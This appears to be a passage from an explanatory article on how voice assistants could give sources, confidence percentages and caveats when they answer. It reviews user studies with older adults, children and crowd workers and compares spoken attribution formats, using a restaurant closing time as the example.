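Gaiser continued this work in a doctoral thesis on smart speakers, written at the research institute IWM. According to the institute's news item *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), users appreciate the convenience of smart speakers but rarely question the answers. Gaiser thinks interactive ways of verifying an answer could help, but only for people who use them.

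### Reasons, percentages and warnings

A voice assistant in the home could cite a smoke detector, a smartwatch or something the user said last week, as well as websites. In *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*, Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people aged 65 to 78 what they thought of explanations that cite sources like these. All but one took part as couples, and one partner in each couple had mild cognitive impairment.

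The researchers showed participants storyboards about a household robot and read its explanations aloud. When the robot reminded someone to stretch, for example, it could explain that the person had mentioned feeling sore, that their smartwatch showed they had been sitting for over an hour, or that they hadn't moved around all morning. In a fourth version, it said only that it was about 85% confident this was a good time to stretch.

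The confidence percentages received the fewest positive ratings, both for routine reminders and for emergencies. One participant said, "If she says she's 92% confident, I want to know based on what." Explanations based on past conversations did best for reminders, and those based on sensor readings did best for emergencies. Participants described the sensor readings as factual and trustworthy, though another participant asked what would happen if the watch was wrong.

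The comparison put percentages at a disadvantage because the robot gave no other reason with them. "I'm about 95% confident that I detected smoke" might have been rated higher if the robot had added that the smoke detector had gone off. A few participants, mainly those with technical backgrounds or more experience of technology, were open to percentages if the robot put them in context or in everyday words. Participants were also rating the usefulness of reminders and alerts, not their trust in answers to questions.

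In a Georgia Tech article (2026), Mathur says that younger people, unlike these older adults, like to see numbers in explanations and tend to rely on them too much. The study had no younger participants, so this comparison depends on other research. If it is right, hearing "I'm 92% sure" could make younger users too trusting and older users too wary.

In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) tested two kinds of evidence on 140 older adults, who heard recorded explanations and could read transcripts. For example, an assistant reminding someone to take out the trash cited either their stated preference for Thursday mornings or a sensor showing that the bin was full. Sensor readings were especially helpful in emergencies. People also responded better to a warm, considerate manner, whichever evidence the assistant cited. Every explanation cited some evidence, so the experiment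 doesn't show how much better citing evidence is than citing none.

If a voice assistant gives a restaurant's closing time and adds "Its website says so", the user at least learns where the answer came from, and can ignore it if they know that the website is never up to date. Adding "I'm 90% sure" instead gives the user nothing to follow up.

An assistant could give its source, its confidence and a warning together, but people may not appreciate the extra detail. In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024) tested this with 160 online workers, using written answers. Each worker judged three-sentence answers to ten questions. Most workers also saw explanations, which gave the source passage, the system's confidence and, if the answer had flaws, a warning about its limitations. Some answers contained errors or were one-sided,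 and some explanations were wrong too.

Workers rated answers without explanations the most useful, whether or not the answers were flawed. Łajewska and colleagues suggest that explanations either clutter an answer or make people more critical of it. Being more critical would help people when the answer is wrong, but a lower usefulness rating could reflect either criticism or annoyance. The source and confidence always appeared together, so it is also unclear which of them people disliked.

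In some versions, the source passage was on the right topic but didn't support the answer. None of the workers mentioned this mismatch in their comments, even though they had the passage in front of them and a link to the full page. A listener who hears only the name of a website can't notice such a mismatch.

Clutter would be worse in speech than in text. An answer with a source, a confidence level and a caveat might sound like this: "According to its website, the Taco Bell on Glenwood closes at 11:30 tonight. I'm 80% confident in this answer. The page may be out of date." That is 28 spoken words, or about 11 seconds, for a ten-word answer. A reader could skip the last two sentences, but a listener has to sit through them or interrupt the assistant.

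### When the assistant sends a link

A link lets listeners check an answer, which speech alone does not, but not everyone trusts links. In *Measuring Users' Trust in VIA Responses*, Kang and Rau (2025) tested 300 people with a voice assistant that a person was secretly operating. A third were children aged 6 to 11, a third adults aged 22 to 59, and a third adults aged 66 to 79. The assistant responded in seven forms made up of pictures, text and links.

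The younger adults generally trusted the information highly, whatever its form. The oldest group trusted pictures and text more than links because they worried about online scams. Children had little trust in links, largely because their parents had warned them, and combining text with a link lowered their trust further.

These reactions are sensible, since an unexpected link on a phone looks like a scam. They also count against the idea that references raise trust, because a link to a good page could make an older person doubt a correct answer. An assistant could reduce the suspicion by asking before it sends anything and by naming the website aloud. However, Kang and Rau's results are about how much people trusted the information, and people who distrust links in general might still open one from their own assistant.

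### Ways to give a source

The table shows how an assistant could give the same closing time with and without a source.

| Form | What the assistant says | Length in words |
|---|---|---|
| No source | "The Taco Bell on Glenwood closes at 11:30 tonight." | 10 |
| Short attribution | "According to its website, the Taco Bell on Glenwood closes at 11:30 tonight." | 14 |
| Source on request | The ten-word answer, then, if the user asks, "From the restaurant's website, updated this week." | 10, or 17 if the user asks |
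| Link to a phone | "The Taco Bell on Glenwood closes at 11:30 tonight. I've sent the link to your phone." | 17 |
| Source on a screen | The ten-word answer, while the screen shows the page's name, date and opening hours | 10 |

Of these forms, only the short attribution ensures that every listener hears the source. It adds four words and lets listeners judge the source's reputation, as Gaiser and Utz's participants did. But it leaves out the page's age, which often matters more than reputation for a closing time. Adding four more words, as in "According to its website, last updated in March", alerts the listener to the most likely mistake, an out-of-date closing time.

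Giving the source on request suits people who want short answers. Participants in the storyboard study by Mathur and colleagues liked the idea of an assistant that gives a brief explanation first and adds detail if they ask. One said "you don't want her to assume you want everything every time." If the user's question takes five words ("Where did you get that?") and the reply takes seven, giving the source on request takes less time on average than including a short attribution in every answer, unless more than a third of users ask.

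Listeners who don't notice that a source is missing are unlikely to ask for one, so letting users ask about sources works best as an addition to a short attribution. A user who has heard "according to its website" could ask for the date or the exact wording.

Announcing a link sent to the listener's phone takes almost twice as long as giving a short attribution, and it doesn't tell them what the source is. A link is more useful for something they will want to keep, such as a recipe or instructions for taking a drug. A driver shouldn't open it until they have parked, which may be too late to check whether a restaurant is open before driving there.

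Showing the source on a screen adds no listening time and lets users check it as quickly as they could in a written excerpt, provided they are looking at the screen. People tend to believe a spoken answer whether or not they hear a source, so someone across the room may never think to walk over to look at the screen.

An assistant could save words by naming a source aloud only when it is weak. According to Gaiser and Utz's figures, listeners already treat an answer without a source as they would one from a trustworthy source, so leaving out a good source would give them roughly the right impression. If 80 of 100 answers came from good sources and each attribution took four words, the attributions would take 80 words instead of 400.

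When a voice assistant doesn't name a source, the listener can't tell whether it found a good one, answered from memory, or mistook a bad source for a good one. Even a reputable source may not support the answer, as sometimes happens with Google's written summaries. Naming the source every time is safer for answers that matter. An assistant that answers from memory can briefly add, "I haven't looked this up."

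Naming two sources is worth the time when they disagree. "Its website says 11:30, but another listing says midnight" takes ten words to say, as many as the plain answer, although it leaves out the street. It tells the user where both times came from and gives a reason for doubt, which a percentage doesn't. Gaiser and Utz also suggest that smart speakers should tell users about contradictory answers before giving a result.

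### What voice assistants have done in practice

Smart speakers have often given no source. Gaiser and Utz cite a 2021 audit by Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos, which found that most of Alexa's answers to questions about the news were of unknown origin. Alexa was using Microsoft's Bing for searches, and in 2022 *The New York Times* reported that Bing showed more untrustworthy websites than Google for searches about conspiracy theories. A listener who heard no source could not have known whether an answer came from one of those websites.

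The audit is old, but in April 2026 IWM still said that smart speakers such as Alexa often give information without visible sources. Utz (2024) notes in *Before buying a voice assistant for Christmas, you should worry about misinformation* that companies now market voice assistants for sophisticated tasks and that more people use them to look up facts. A missing source matters more for a question about a news event than for one about the weather.

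Some assistants with screens have shown their sources there and said little or nothing aloud. Siri did this in the 2020 cancer screening test, and so did the Nest Hub that annoyed Perrigo. Someone who can't see the screen gets no source unless the device can read the page out. Sending a link to a phone is better, because blind people can use a screen reader, software that speaks the text on a display. But they have to find the phone, open the link and listen through the page for the right line, which is a lot of work to confirm a closing time.

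The spoken forms serve these users best, and they also suit people who can't read well or have their hands full. A short attribution gives them the same information as everyone else. If they ask to check the answer, the assistant could read out the relevant line, just as a text assistant can show an excerpt. The line might say that the dining room closes at 11:30 and the drive-through at 1am, so the listener would know which time applied to them.
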